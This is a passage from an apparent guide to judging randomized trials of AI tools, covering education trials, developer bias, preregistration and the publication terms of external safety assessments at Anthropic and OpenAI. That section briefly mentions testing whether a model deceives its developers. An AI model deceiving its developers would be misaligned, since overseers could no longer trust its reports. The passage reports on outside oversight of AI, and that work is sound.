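
The easiest improvement is to use earlier results. The agency already plans to measure correct decisions from October to December, before anyone has the assistant. If a team was unusually good in those months, the analysis can allow for it, so less of the difference at the end is due to chance in which teams were assigned the assistant. The gain can be large, because a team's past average often predicts its future average better than a person's past results predict their future results.

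Another option is to draw lots among the caseworkers within each team, so that ten get the assistant and ten don't. A good manager then helps both groups equally, and the differences between teams drop out of the comparison. With a baseline measure that explains half of the remaining variation, the calculation is

2.8 × √[(0.90 × 0.50) / (0.25 × 2,400)] = 0.08 SD

which matches the effect the agency expects, with the 120 teams it already has.

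| How the agency draws lots | What the baseline explains | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Among teams | No baseline | 0.19 SD |
| Among teams | Half of all variation | 0.14 SD |
| Among teams | 80% of the variation between teams, half of the variation within them | 0.11 SD |
| Among caseworkers within teams | No baseline | 0.11 SD |
| Among caseworkers within teams | Half of the variation within teams | 0.08 SD |

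The drawback is spillover. If the caseworkers without the assistant pick up a third of its benefit from their colleagues, the measured effect falls from 0.08 to 0.05 SD, and the chance of detecting it falls from 83 percent to about 50 percent. A larger sample would make the effect easier to detect, but the estimate would still be too low.

The better choice depends on how closely people work together. If caseworkers mostly handle their own files, the agency should randomize caseworkers within teams. If they work together closely, it should still randomize whole teams and focus on collecting good baseline data. In the table's best case, about 210 teams would be enough to detect an effect of 0.08 SD, so one other agency of the same size could provide the remaining teams. If no partner is available, the trial may still be worth running because it could detect a large benefit or harm.

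### Thirty instructors at the University of Maryland

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland ran a trial of an AI study assistant it had built, and the results show how much the number of groups matters. Barshay reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study before the university released the assistant to all 40,000 students.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested an assistant that ran on GPT-4o inside the university's course website. It answered students' questions from the slides, readings and video transcripts that each instructor had selected. The study put 30 instructors into small groups who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly assigned instructors within each group. Fifteen got the assistant for their classes and 15 taught without it. The classes had 2,379 students in total,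 in subjects from English to biology.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grades | −0.37 SD | −0.29 SD (p below .10) |
| Participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions | −0.90 SD | Similar |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD | Similar |
| Pages viewed on the course website | −0.37 SD | Similar |

Homework scores either didn't change or fell. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students.

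If the assistant caused these losses, it did more damage than almost any product in the large school trials. But the study had only 30 instructors, with about 79 students each. If a tenth of the variation in grades lies between instructors, those 2,379 students provide about as much information as 270 independently sampled students, and the minimum detectable effect is roughly 0.34 SD. Grouping similar courses should have lowered that somewhat, but a p-value between .05 and .10 for an estimate of −0.29 implies a standard error of 0.15 to 0.18. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to zero or slightly above.

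Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of students with access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it in just one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and maths courses, around exam dates. If the whole loss of 0.29 SD came from using the assistant, users would have lost an average of about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, often after a single session.

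Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced other learning activities. A student who can ask a chatbot has less reason to read the course page, join a discussion or email the instructor. In the treated classes, students who used the assistant were more likely than those who didn't to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74 percent of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

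Displacement may well have harmed some users, but it can't easily explain a fall in the average when 85 percent of students never opened the assistant. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) reports that grades also fell among non-users, and that the official assistant may have made AI in general seem more acceptable. Students might then have done more of their work with ChatGPT. This is possible because they had access to other AI tools, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026). To test it, researchers would need to know how much students in both groups used those tools.

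Bartanen doesn't think the main claims hold up. With so little use, he would have expected an effect close to zero, and he argues that a reader could reasonably dismiss the large negative results for that reason alone. He also objects to the word "tutoring", because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term.

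This surprising result may be real, but chance is a serious alternative explanation. Final grades depend on how strictly an instructor marks, and participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions the instructor sets. With 15 instructors in each group, random assignment could easily have given the assistant to a few more of the strict markers, or of those who set less online work. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses, but not between instructors.

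The exaggeration that affects findings of benefit also affects findings of harm. Suppose the assistant really lowered grades by 0.05 SD. In a trial with a standard error of 0.16, the estimate would be significant only about 6 percent of the time. The significant estimates would average 0.38 SD in size, and nearly one in five would wrongly indicate a benefit.

The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives the 0.37 SD fall in grades but not the less certain figure for all courses. The version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference gives both, and uses "may reduce" for the tutor's effect on engagement where the working paper uses "may displace". Rice, a co-author, was more cautious than either abstract. A week before Bartanen published his critique, she told Palmer, "We don't have clear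 findings from the study." The university has held back the wider release.

That was a sensible decision. The trial is only weak evidence that the assistant does serious harm, but a large benefit is unlikely because the top of the interval is so close to zero, at least for the assistant as these instructors set it up. The obvious next step is to check the grades that the same 30 instructors gave in earlier terms. If those with the assistant already gave lower grades than the others, much of the apparent harm would disappear.

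### Using earlier years as a baseline

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) built that kind of check into the trial they report in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help from the researchers. Some made tutors for exam practice, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. A lottery decided whether each class started straight away or a term later.

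The researchers measured learning with exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. They compared each class's results with those of the same class in earlier years, so an instructor who always sets hard exams wouldn't distort the comparison. Scores rose by 0.26 SD more in the classes with AI than in the others, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. The researchers detected no change in engagement or in students' course ratings.

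Even with 7,200 students, the interval is almost as wide as Maryland's, because the analysis of learning uses 44 class-terms (one class in one term) from the experiment and 67 from before it. The standard error is 0.12, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.34 SD. If the true effect were 0.10, the significant positive estimates from a trial like this would average about 0.30. The researchers also left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams had changed substantially. They had planned this in advance, but it could still unbalance the groups if having access to AI led some instructors to rewrite their exams.

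The two estimates differ by 0.55 SD, more than chance would easily produce if both standard errors are right. Li and colleagues credit their positive result to letting instructors design the tools. They may be right, but instructors in every treated class could do this, so the trial couldn't test whether it mattered. The instructors came up with 33 types of AI use, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too little statistical power to tell which worked better.

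## Limiting the developer's influence on the result

In the trial across 19 universities, the researchers who measured the learning gains had also helped instructors build the AI tools. Other AI studies have similar ties. Medly paid for the evaluation of its science tutor, and the University of Maryland tested an assistant that it had built. Education researchers have found that such ties make a large difference to results on average, though they don't mean that a particular result is wrong.

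### Larger effects for the same product

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) sorts reading and maths studies from the What Works Clearinghouse by who ran or paid for them. The Hechinger Report, covering a 2019 draft, counted 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies, the oldest from 1984. A study counted as a developer study if the product's inventor, its distributor or an employee of either took part in the research, or if the developer hired an outside researcher to do it. By that rule, the Medly evaluation and the Maryland trial are both developer studies.

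Developer studies reported effects about 1.7 times as large as independent ones. Where independent researchers found 0.10 SD, a developer would typically have found 0.17 SD.

Wolf and colleagues compared developer-commissioned and independent studies of the same programme, to check whether developers' effects were larger only because companies with good products are more willing to pay for a study. In the draft, which had 18 programmes with both kinds of study, the developers' effects were about 80 percent larger. In the final version, they were 70 percent larger. The researchers also allowed for the type of programme, the pupils' age and the size of the study, because tutoring, younger pupils and small samples tend to go with larger effects. They conclude, in the abstract reprinted in *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more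 effective.

That seems right, although 18 programmes is not many, and some developers may have given schools more support than the independent trials did.

Dividing every developer's result by 1.7 would be too crude, because the ratio is only an average. Maryland's trial of its own assistant found that grades fell, and Microsoft's trial of Copilot found no change in how much work people did.

### How bias gets in without fraud

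Rebecca Wolf, the lead researcher, told The Hechinger Report that she thought there was fraud in some cases, but not all. Much of the gap could come from which results reach the public. A government or foundation that pays for an independent study expects a report even if the results are disappointing, whereas a company can withhold them. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results more often than independent researchers do. Wolf suspects that companies call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

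Suppose a product's true effect is 0.10 SD, and its developer runs many trials, each with a standard error of 0.10. If the developer publishes only the better half of the results, the published average will be 0.18 SD, even if every published trial is flawless. That is a larger exaggeration than Wolf and colleagues found. A clearinghouse can't correct for this, because its reviewers can rate only the studies they can find.

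Companies need pilots to find out whether pupils can log in or whether a test is too hard. A study is a real pilot only if the company decided it was one before seeing the results.

Dropping pupils from a trial can bias the evidence as much as leaving out whole studies. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, described a study that dropped struggling pupils from the treated group if they didn't complete the programme, but kept every struggling pupil in the control group. The Fast ForWord trial had a similar fault. Wolf also found a developer study that removed some pupils after the lottery had put them in the treated group. If a product has no effect but the researchers drop the lowest-scoring tenth of the treated pupils, the rest will average about 0.20 SD above the control group. Few exclusions are that selective, but even a quarter of that bias would nearly equal the average effect in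 large school trials.

Developers can also raise their results by writing the test themselves, reporting only on pupils who used the product as recommended, or searching for a group that did well. If a product has no effect and the developer looks at 20 separate groups of pupils, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit.

People who believe in their product can make all these choices in good faith. They may exclude a pupil who left after a week because that seems too short a time to judge the programme, and they may test what the programme taught because that seems fair. Wolf asked researchers who had heard her present the results whether they were surprised, and all of them said no.

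### What developers can contribute

Keeping developers out of research altogether would make many AI studies worse. Khanmigo recorded every message, so Oreopoulos and Low could show how seldom pupils asked it for help. Developers can also pay for large trials, which few schools or charities could afford for each new product.

Developers know their product better than an outside team does. An outside team may set it up badly or miss a fault that the developer's engineers would have spotted quickly, and the trial will then understate the benefit. A study with close support from the developer is a reasonable way to find out what a product can do in good conditions, as long as nobody presents the result as what an ordinary buyer will get.

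One compromise is to split the work between the developer and an outside evaluator. The developer supplies the product, fixes faults and hands over the logs. The evaluator carries out the random assignment, holds the outcome data and decides whom to include in the analysis. The developer can still pay the evaluator if the contract guarantees payment whatever the result. But an evaluator who hopes for more work from the same company has a reason to please it, which may be why Wolf and colleagues put commissioned studies in the developer group.

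### Google and Eedi's trial of LearnLM

Developers can test their own systems quickly, as Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, did in 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained further for teaching. The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, in five UK schools that already used Eedi.

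Pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help if they answered a unit's first question incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a written hint matched to their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform then randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, with a human tutor approving, editing or replacing each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it. The screen looked the same in both cases.

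| Help after a wrong answer | Solved the same question on the second try | Solved any remaining question in the unit | Solved the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most, because pupils faced a new topic without having just discussed the answer. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, or about 0.11 SD, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent and call this "a clear advantage", but that leaves about a one in sixteen chance that it was no better. Their calculation also started from weak assumptions about the size of the effect, so a reader who starts from the small effects in most large school trials should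 expect a gain of less than 5.5 points.

The same pupils got both kinds of tutoring, so differences between pupils largely cancel out. Eedi owns the platform that supplied the questions, but both kinds of tutoring covered the same material, so the questions didn't obviously favour LearnLM. However, the tutors always knew which kind of session they were in. One said she had come to feel disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions, and such disappointment may have made tutors try less hard in those sessions.

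The outcome also includes only pupils who reached the next unit. Tutors said LearnLM's persistent questions frustrated some pupils. If frustrated pupils were more likely to stop before the next unit, the 66.2 percent is a little too high. But several tutors also said they had picked up teaching ideas from LearnLM. If they used those ideas when they tutored alone, the trial understated the difference.

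The trial can't show how well LearnLM would teach without a tutor. Tutors changed about a quarter of its 3,617 messages, most often to adjust the pace of the conversation. The trial therefore compared tutors who had AI drafts with tutors who didn't, although "AI tutoring" in the title suggests something more automatic. The trial also didn't measure whether tutors could help more pupils at once, which is the main hope for making tutoring cheaper. Google and Eedi tried that only afterwards, in an informal simulation.

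The evidence on safety has a similar limit. The researchers report no harmful messages and only five factual errors, or 0.1 percent of all messages. But they looked for errors among the messages that tutors had changed. If a tutor overlooked a mistake and approved the message, the mistake wouldn't be counted.

Google and Eedi call the trial exploratory and recommend a better one, in which each pupil gets one kind of support for several months and then takes an external standardised test. An independent evaluator could run that trial, but probably with a different model. The version of LearnLM used in the classroom trial was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google and Eedi advise anyone repeating the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

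### Publishing the plan first

If researchers publish their plan before the data arrive, a reader can see which choices they made in advance. The plan should state the main outcome and when it will be measured, define who counts as a user, list any subgroups and explain how the analysis will treat people who leave the study. Google and Eedi describe all three of their outcomes as primary, and the abstract gives figures for the one with the largest gap between LearnLM and human tutors. The other two may have left little room for a difference, since human tutors already had success rates above 90 percent on them, but naming a single main outcome in advance would have determined which result the abstract should report.

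The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness, an American research association, opened a public registry for trial plans in 2018. Registration lets outsiders notice when a planned trial never reports a result, though it can't force a company to publish a bad one. Evaluators can still depart from a registered plan, and will sometimes have to, because schools change timetables and suppliers update models. They should date and explain each change and, where possible, also report the result of the original analysis.

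*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects human performance. They cover whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, whom the result applies to, whether the statistics support it and whether outsiders can check it. For new claims about AI's impact, the paper recommends requiring a p-value below .005 instead of the usual .05. It also recommends calling results "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not significant.

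The threshold is stricter because false positives can set a bad precedent in a young field. Suppose one in ten new AI products helps, and researchers test 1,000 products in trials with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual threshold. They will find 80 of the 100 real benefits and about 22 false ones. At a threshold of .005, the same trials will produce only about two false benefits but find just 50 of the real ones.

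That protection would make an effect much harder for the agency to detect. If it draws lots among its 120 teams without a baseline, its chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 SD falls from 21 percent to about 5 percent. Even if it draws lots among caseworkers within teams and has a good baseline, the chance falls from 83 percent to about 55 percent.

Requiring a p-value below .005 guards against chance findings but not against bias. Medly's result would pass easily, even though many participants dropped out and the company funded the trial. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced software developers down would fail, although METR had no product to sell. A buyer learns more from the confidence interval and how the researchers ran the trial than from whether the result meets the threshold.

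### What to disclose

The report of an AI trial should include the model's version and settings, the prompts the developer built into the product, what users saw on screen, any updates and every departure from the plan. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later trial tested the same thing. Google and Eedi name their model and print its prompt in an appendix, which is good practice for a commercial product.

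The 2026 guidelines describe four increasing levels of openness. At the first, researchers state what they did, including whether they registered a plan. At the second, they share the plan, data and code. At the third, an independent party checks that the plan predates the data and that the code produces the published numbers. At the fourth, other researchers repeat the analysis, try reasonable alternatives and run the study again with new participants.

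Some of the evidence behind these levels comes from other fields. The guidelines cite a project in which independent analysts reached the same broad conclusion as the original researchers 74 percent of the time, but closely matched their numbers only 34 percent of the time. When researchers in the social and behavioural sciences repeated studies with new data, the effects were typically less than half as large as in the original studies. Many of the original researchers had no product to promote, so independence alone doesn't make a result reliable.

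The guidelines also include a standard sentence for reporting a result, with blanks for the people, the comparison, the estimate and the period. Reported this way, the LearnLM result would be less striking than the paper's title, but a head teacher could act on it. It would read roughly like this: among pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools that used Eedi, giving tutors LearnLM's drafts raised success on the next topic by an estimated 5.5 percentage points (−1.4 to +12.4), compared with tutors working alone, over seven weeks.

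Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines give more reliable answers, and the guidelines include this caveat. The agency can use them as a checklist, but it shouldn't use them to pass or fail suppliers.

### The right to publish

Even a well-planned outside evaluation can't help the public if the company can block publication. In autumn 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed terms with outside assessors. These agreements cover safety work, such as testing whether a model deceives its developers, rather than trials of how much AI helps users, but they show what a contract can say about publication.

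Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and would publish their risk assessments. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article that quotes the terms, says Anthropic can't veto METR's reports.

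A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research.

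| Assessment | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether it thinks each removal was justified |
| METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended heavily on what Anthropic removed |
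| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

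It is clearly better for readers if a developer can remove only narrow, fixed categories of information, rather than anything non-public. For example, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November report, which it described as protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But they can't judge the missing evidence for themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

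The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the removals. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly addresses this problem, because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Giving the complete version to someone outside the company would be more convincing.

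A right to publish is also of little use if the evaluator has little access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's assessors had much less access than its chief executive had promised in September and could not see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Ownership can also affect an evaluator's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

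### Terms for the agency's contract

A supplier has far fewer reasons for secrecy in an impact trial than in a safety assessment, because nobody can learn how to build a model from the number of correct decisions that caseworkers make. The agency can therefore insist on stronger terms than METR or Transluce got. It should do so before it buys the licences, while the supplier still wants the sale.

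The supplier could have 30 days to read the draft report, correct factual errors and point out genuine trade secrets. The evaluator would have the final say on every change and publish after the 30 days, even if the supplier objected, and the supplier could publish a reply. The contract should also give the evaluator the raw usage logs, since a supplier that sends only summaries can choose what counts as use. The agency should check that the software licence doesn't forbid publishing test results, because a ban would undo these protections.

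The agency has an interest in the result too. A director who has spent two years arguing for the assistant won't want to find that it made no difference, and could quietly call the trial a pilot, as a company might. So the evaluator should report to someone who had no part in choosing the product, such as the head of audit. The agency should publish the plan before the January teams get their accounts, and commit to publishing the result by a fixed date.

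## Interpreting a result and combining it with others

At the end of the year, the agency may find no significant difference in correct decisions between teams with the assistant and teams without it. This may mean that the assistant doesn't work, but four other explanations are possible, and each calls for a different response.

### Five readings of a null result

| Reading | How it shows in the data | What to do next |
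|---|---|---|
| The trial was too imprecise | The interval includes both zero and a benefit large enough to justify the cost | Add teams, use a better baseline or combine the result with a similar trial |
| Hardly anyone used the product | The logs show little use | Find out why, fix any faults and test the product again with more support |
| The control group had the same help | Both groups used AI about equally often | Ask whether the free tools are good enough, or test against a group without AI |
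| The outcome couldn't show the benefit | Results were near the maximum at the start, or closer measures improved while the main one didn't | Run a new trial with an outcome that has room to change |
| The product has no useful effect | Use was high in the treated group only, the outcome had room to change, and the whole interval lies below the smallest worthwhile benefit | Stop paying for it, or negotiate a lower price |

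More than one reading can apply to the same study. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) followed 19 students through a semester of AI-assisted learning. Their average score for critical thinking disposition rose by 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.70 to 4.59. With so few students, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised change of about 0.67, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The students also started at 81 percent of the usable scale, which left little room to improve. The researchers rightly call the result uninformative about small or moderate changes.

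Suppose the agency's estimate is 0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10. That is 0.05 extra correct decisions per caseworker per week, with an interval from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.25. At the prices assumed below, the assistant pays for itself at about 0.05 SD. The interval extends above that, so the trial is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

The logs and the anonymous survey might show that 60 percent of staff in the treated teams used AI regularly, compared with 45 percent in the control teams, who had their own chatbots. Dividing the trial's estimated effect by this 15-point difference gives an effect on users of 0.13 SD, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.67. That interval is so wide that the trial provides almost no evidence about how much AI helps with casework. The trial is more useful for deciding whether to buy the assistant, because it suggests that the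 assistant adds little to what staff already have.

The trial may also have measured the wrong outcome. If applications arrive at a steady rate and the teams already keep up with them, caseworkers can't close more cases however fast they work. Any time they save would appear as shorter waits or less overtime. The agency should check whether the time from application to decision fell in the treated teams before it concludes that nothing changed.

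The agency should write down in advance what would count as low use, such as fewer than a third of treated staff using the assistant regularly. If 60 percent then use it regularly, the supplier can't blame a disappointing result on low use.

### When a small effect is worth having

In 2020 Matthew Kraft, an education economist at Brown University, proposed benchmarks for experiments that measure pupils' attainment with standardised tests. He calls an effect below 0.05 SD small, one from 0.05 to just under 0.20 medium, and one of 0.20 or more large. These thresholds are low because large effects are rare. Contractor and Reyes cite the median effect he found, which was 0.10 SD across 1,942 estimates from 747 randomised trials. By Kraft's benchmarks, the 0.06 SD effect in the Khanmigo trial is medium.

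Kraft also classes a programme's cost per pupil as low if it is less than $500, moderate if it is $500 to just under $4,000, and high if it is $4,000 or more. Finally, he asks whether a programme would be easy, reasonable or hard to expand. A programme that needs hundreds of excellent tutors is harder to expand than one that needs only a website, even if the tutoring works better in a trial.

A hypothetical maths program costs $20 per pupil and raises scores by 0.05 SD, while tutoring costs $2,000 per pupil and raises them by 0.30 SD. The program's gain works out to 0.25 SD per $100, compared with 0.015 SD for tutoring. A district with 5,000 pupils and $500,000 could give every pupil the program for $100,000 and spend the rest on tutoring for 200 of them.

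Tutoring can still be worth the district's money, because a pupil who is far behind can't gain 0.30 SD by using the cheap program six times. The licence price also leaves out the lesson time the software uses.

Kraft's thresholds are for school tests, so the agency needs its own. Suppose the assistant costs £500 a year per caseworker, including training and support, and employing a caseworker costs £45,000 a year. The assistant then has to raise output by about 1.1 percent to pay for itself. Caseworkers make about 10.7 correct decisions a week, so each would need to make about 0.12 more a week, an increase of roughly 0.05 SD.

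| Effect of the offer | Extra correct decisions per caseworker per week | Value per caseworker per year | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | 0.05 | £210 | −£290 |
| 0.05 SD | 0.12 | about £500 | about zero |
| 0.08 SD | 0.20 | £840 | £340 |
| 0.10 SD | 0.25 | £1,050 | £550 |

At the estimated effect of 0.02 SD, the assistant would cost the agency more than it is worth. But if the true effect were at the top of the interval, the net gain across 2,400 caseworkers would be about £1.3 million a year, so a second trial could easily be worth paying for. These figures assume that the agency can use the extra capacity, for example to reduce a backlog. They also leave out the harm from wrong decisions, which could outweigh the savings.

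### Adding trials together

If another agency has tested the same assistant, combining the two results is cheaper than running a bigger trial. The usual method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, so a trial with twice the standard error gets a quarter of the weight.

Suppose the two agencies find effects of 0.07 and 0.09 SD, each with a standard error of 0.05. The intervals run from −0.03 to 0.17 and from −0.01 to 0.19, so neither result is significant. Their weighted average is 0.08 SD with a standard error of 0.035, so its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15. Together, the two results are reasonable evidence of a benefit, although someone who counted successes and failures would record two failures.

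Estimates of 0.30 and −0.14 SD would also average 0.08 SD, but the assistant would apparently have helped in one agency and done harm in the other. A third agency would learn almost nothing from that average, and would want to know why the effects differed before buying the assistant.

Trials also have to estimate the same quantity before their results can be combined. Contractor and Reyes found an effect of 0.28 SD for students who were allowed to use AI and 0.41 SD for those who used it because they were allowed to. A reviewer who averages the effect of being allowed to use AI from one study with the effect of using it from another will get a number that estimates neither effect.

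### How reviewers screen studies of AI in schools

Researchers have to decide which studies are good enough before averaging them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford review, did this for AI in schools using standards from the What Works Clearinghouse. Of 818 papers, only 20 had strong causal evidence, and none of the 20 tested effects on students in American schools.

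Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review in November. They considered another 868 papers, of which 201 used random assignment or compared similar groups. A language model did the first screening, and 97 papers went on to human reviewers, who kept 32, bringing the total to 52. Five of the new papers studied students in American schools. The language model may have excluded some good studies before anyone read them, and most of the papers came from a single preprint archive.

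Across studies, AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces work for them, but neither use consistently improves learning. A few studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether they last longer.

Walker and colleagues describe the findings without calculating an overall average, which seems wise. In earlier research, real-time suggestions from AI particularly helped less experienced and lower-rated tutors. In a newer study, a general chatbot for teachers lowered achievement among the students of lower-performing teachers. Both tools are "AI for educators", but averaging their effects wouldn't help a school decide whether to use either one.

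### What a rating hides

A well-run trial can earn a high rating even if the control group got nothing, the test covered only what the product taught, or hardly anyone used the product. Random assignment in the Nigerian trial of Copilot, for example, couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra lessons.

Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about programme evaluation, has published a series on how the clearinghouse's reviews sometimes make ineffective programmes look effective. This can happen when tests favour the treated pupils, as with Daisy Quest.

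A rating also applies to a whole package. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Changing how we think about ‘what works’* explains that teaching methods, materials, training and support usually come together, so a trial seldom shows which part worked. The foundation has therefore begun to classify programmes by which of 78 smaller components they contain. For example, a teacher who comments on pupils' writing as they work and a maths program that marks each answer both give feedback during a task. Comparing components across trials could suggest which ones matter, but programmes with the same component differ in many other ways, so researchers would still have to test the suggestion.

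A rating for an AI product may also refer to a version that the supplier has since replaced.

### The What Works Clearinghouse after the 2025 cuts

The clearinghouse belongs to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. In early 2025 the Trump administration removed 90 percent of the institute's staff and $900 million of its contracts, according to an opinion article in Education Week (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Getting ‘What Works’ in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* reports that the cuts included the contracts that made the clearinghouse's work possible. One was a $23.3 million contract to help outside evaluators of federally funded projects. The government cancelled it less than a month after it began, according to the institute's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*.

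Some of the work has resumed. In June 2025, the department said it planned to reinstate 20 of the more than 100 research contracts it had cancelled (Toppo, *Months After Deep Cuts, Education Researchers See Reason for Cautious Optimism*). By February 2026, the clearinghouse had completed 271 new study reviews since October 2025 and revised its review rules (Institute of Education Sciences, *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available*, 2026).

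The clearinghouse's future role is less certain. That same month, the department published recommendations by Amber Northern, a research director at the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank. She recommended limiting the clearinghouse to practice guides and similar tools for educators, instead of having it judge which studies are rigorous. Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) reports that the department didn't commit to adopting her recommendations.

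Guides would be more useful to most teachers than ratings of individual studies, and critics have long called the clearinghouse "the nothing works clearinghouse". But *Imagine There's No Politics*, Education Next's review of Northern's report, points out that only a modest number of topics have strong evidence. Someone also has to check the studies behind each guide. If the clearinghouse stopped doing this, other groups could still use its published standards, as the Stanford researchers do, but schools would have to decide which groups to trust.

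### The retracted ChatGPT average

A meta-analysis of poor studies can look more authoritative than any of the studies in it. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by an average of 0.867 SD, about 14 times the average effect in the 141-trial review of large school programmes. Readers opened the paper 492,000 times and researchers cited it 270 times, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

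The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, saying that discrepancies in the analysis undermined confidence in its conclusions, so its average can no longer serve as evidence. The notice gave no details, but critics had already found problems. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports many errors in the data taken from the original studies. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, objected that Wang and Fan hadn't assessed the quality of the studies, and that 33 of the 51 had fewer than 35 students using ChatGPT. In studies that small, an estimate must be about 0.47 SD or more to be statistically significant, so if journals mostly publish significant benefits, the published average will be too high even if every calculation is correct.

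Many of the comparisons were also unfair. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind Wang and Fan's paper and one other meta-analysis. Most of these studies did not give the ChatGPT and control groups comparable teaching, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. ChatGPT may still have helped some of these students, but the studies can't show by how much.

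The problems go beyond one paper. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. He examined 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and found serious errors in all 14. In one underlying study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. He also found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

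### Averages from zero to 0.76

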